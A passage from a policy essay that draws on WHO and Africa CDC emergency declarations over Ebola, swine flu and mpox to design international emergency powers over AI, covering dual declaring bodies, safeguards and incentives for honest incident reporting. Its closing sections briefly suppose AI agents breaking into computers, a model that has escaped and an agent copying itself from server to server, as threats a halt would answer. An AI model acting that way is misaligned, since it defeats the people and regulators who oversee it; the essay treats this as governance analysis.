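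That denial is hard to believe, though some of the worries were legitimate, because the health regulations are meant to avoid unnecessary interference with trade and travel. But the definition of an emergency doesn't mention trade or how governments might react. An official who applied it strictly would declare the emergency and deal with trade in the recommendations. Opinio Juris' *The Declaration of a Public Health Emergency of International Concern* (2020) makes a related legal criticism of the COVID-19 decision, arguing that WHO did not properly interpret and apply the rules its member states had agreed.

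Officials can also have political motives to declare an emergency. Evaborhene cites two scholars who think Tedros overruled his committee and declared mpox an emergency in 2022 partly to restore the authority that WHO had lost during COVID-19. That is a guess about his motive, and he had other reasons to act, since mpox had already reached about 75 countries.

### Two declarations in two days

The African Union responded to the delay over Ebola by setting up its own public health agency, Africa CDC, after the epidemic. In 2022 it gave the agency the power to declare a continental emergency. Africa CDC first used this power on 13 August 2024, over mpox. Thirteen African countries had reported 17,541 cases that year, 160% more than in the same period of 2023. WHO had ended its earlier mpox emergency in 2023, although people in Africa were still catching the disease. It declared a new one the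 day after Africa CDC did.

Evaborhene considers it unclear whether Africa CDC influenced WHO. Tedros had already announced a week earlier that he would convene his committee, but it would have been embarrassing for WHO not to declare an emergency just after Africa's own agency had done so. The continental declaration also led the African Union to release $10.4 million and Africa CDC to reach an agreement with the EU and a manufacturer to distribute 200,000 vaccine doses.

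The two declarations could easily have produced two competing responses. An expert committee advising on changes to the health regulations had warned that regional alerts might fragment a system already under strain. The agencies avoided this by working together, and *Mpox in Africa* reports that their joint team brought 28 partner organisations under one plan and one budget. Small differences in timing remained. In February 2025 WHO's advisers recommended extending the emergency for three months and Africa CDC's recommended six, as Ngongo, Gaye and colleagues (2025) report in *Africa's second plan to stop mpox outbreaks through intensification, integration, and legacy*. WHO ended its emergency that September while Africa CDC kept its own in force, so African health ministers could get conflicting answers about whether the emergency was over.

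Letting a second body declare an emergency on its own reduces missed emergencies but adds false alarms. Suppose each of two bodies misses one real emergency in five and raises an alarm over one harmless event in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated. If either can declare alone, together they miss one emergency in 25 but raise an alarm over about one harmless event in five. If both must agree, they raise an alarm over one harmless event in a hundred but miss more than a third of real emergencies. In practice the gains would be smaller, because both bodies would rely on much the same data and make some of the same mistakes.

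For AI, this suggests letting either of two bodies issue a warning, because unnecessary warnings do fairly little harm, but requiring both to agree on a long halt. The second body could be a regional one such as the European Union, which would be particularly useful in an emergency involving an American or Chinese company whose government had influence over the main body.

### Risks particular to AI

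Emergency powers over AI could protect whoever is already ahead. If a body stopped all large training runs, the company with the best finished model could keep selling it while its rivals could not train a better one. If the body stopped only one company, that company's rivals would gain time to catch up. Every developer would therefore have a reason to lobby the people who declare emergencies. So would governments, and Kreuder-Sonnen warns that powerful states can use an international body's emergency authority for their own ends.

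An AI body would also find it hard to avoid conflicts of interest like the swine flu committee's. The people who know most about a frontier model usually work for its developer or for a competitor. The body could question them as witnesses without giving them a vote, and publish their employers' names at the time instead of a year later.

It would also need an agreed measure of severity, which neither AI nor influenza had when it was needed. Harvey Fineberg, who chaired the review of WHO's swine flu response, argued that response decisions depend on both how far a disease has spread and how severe it is. CIDRAP's *Fineberg* reports that he thought the role of severity was still unsettled five years later. Under Zhang and colleagues' threshold the Hugging Face attack was minor, but Gruetzemacher's severity classes might rank it higher. Whichever measure governments choose, they should forbid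 the body to change it while assessing an event, because WHO's edit to its website made people more suspicious than a poor definition would have.

The most serious of these risks is probably that emergency powers would deter honest reporting. In July 2026 OpenAI's staff shut down a compromised internal system six days before the attack on Hugging Face. If reporting that event could have led an international body to stop all of the company's testing, the staff would have had a strong reason to describe it as a routine fault.

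American aviation deals with a similar problem by having an agency other than the regulator collect reports. Pilots report their mistakes to NASA, which removes names before sharing the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report within ten days, but this protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

The arrangement transfers only partly to AI. A halt is meant to stop a danger, so the body can't waive it while an AI agent is still breaking into computers. But if a company promptly reported a near miss that had ended, the body could promise to respond with questions and at most a short pause of the system concerned. A company that hid the event would risk a longer and broader halt. Companies would believe the promise only after seeing the body keep it several times.

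### What the safeguards cost in speed

| Safeguard | Cost in speed | Known weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sunset clause | None at the start, then a new decision at each renewal | WHO has kept renewing its polio recommendations since 2014 |
| Published reasons | Hours for a short statement | WHO's committees often did not explain which criteria an event met |
| Independent review | None if the measure applies in the meantime | Kadi waited almost seven years for a court to side with him |
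| Blocking vote | None if the order applies during the vote, otherwise about two days in the oil-sharing rules | Governments can be slow to vote against an order that hurts only one of them |
| Separating the body that finds an emergency from the body that acts | A handover of hours or days | The EU has never used its version for financial emergencies |

Most of these safeguards cause little delay if they apply after a measure has started. A halt could begin at once, with a one-page statement of reasons. Governments would have two days to vote it down, independent reviewers would report within two weeks, and the halt would expire after thirty days. The full technical evidence might have to stay secret until engineers had fixed the weakness involved, because publishing it could help an attacker.

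A sunset clause does not guarantee that an emergency measure will end. WHO has kept renewing its three-month recommendations on polio far beyond the outer limit in the health regulations, because nobody with the power to enforce that limit has objected. An AI body would do better to require a larger majority at each renewal, so that measures become harder to keep over time.

The only safeguard that has to come before anyone acts is having one body declare the emergency and another choose the measures. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen suggest letting a committee of member states or a similar body declare the emergency and having officials then choose the measures. For AI it would be better to have technical experts decide whether there is an emergency and governments choose the response, because experts can judge whether a model has escaped but have no special claim to decide which hospitals lose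 a service.

Separating the declaration from decisions about the response might also make missed emergencies less likely. In 2014 Sylvie Briand, a senior WHO official, wrote that she saw a declaration on Ebola as a last resort, partly because WHO would then have to issue recommendations that might hurt the affected countries. An expert body that only had to state whether an AI system was out of control would have less reason to hold back.

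That advantage disappears if national laws make suspension automatic after the finding, since the experts would again be deciding the consequences, as WHO did for the European vaccine contracts. Governments could prevent this by having a national regulator read the published reasons and confirm the suspension within, say, twelve hours. Twelve hours may be too long if an agent is copying itself from server to server, and the regulator might then have to suspend the model before reading the reasons.
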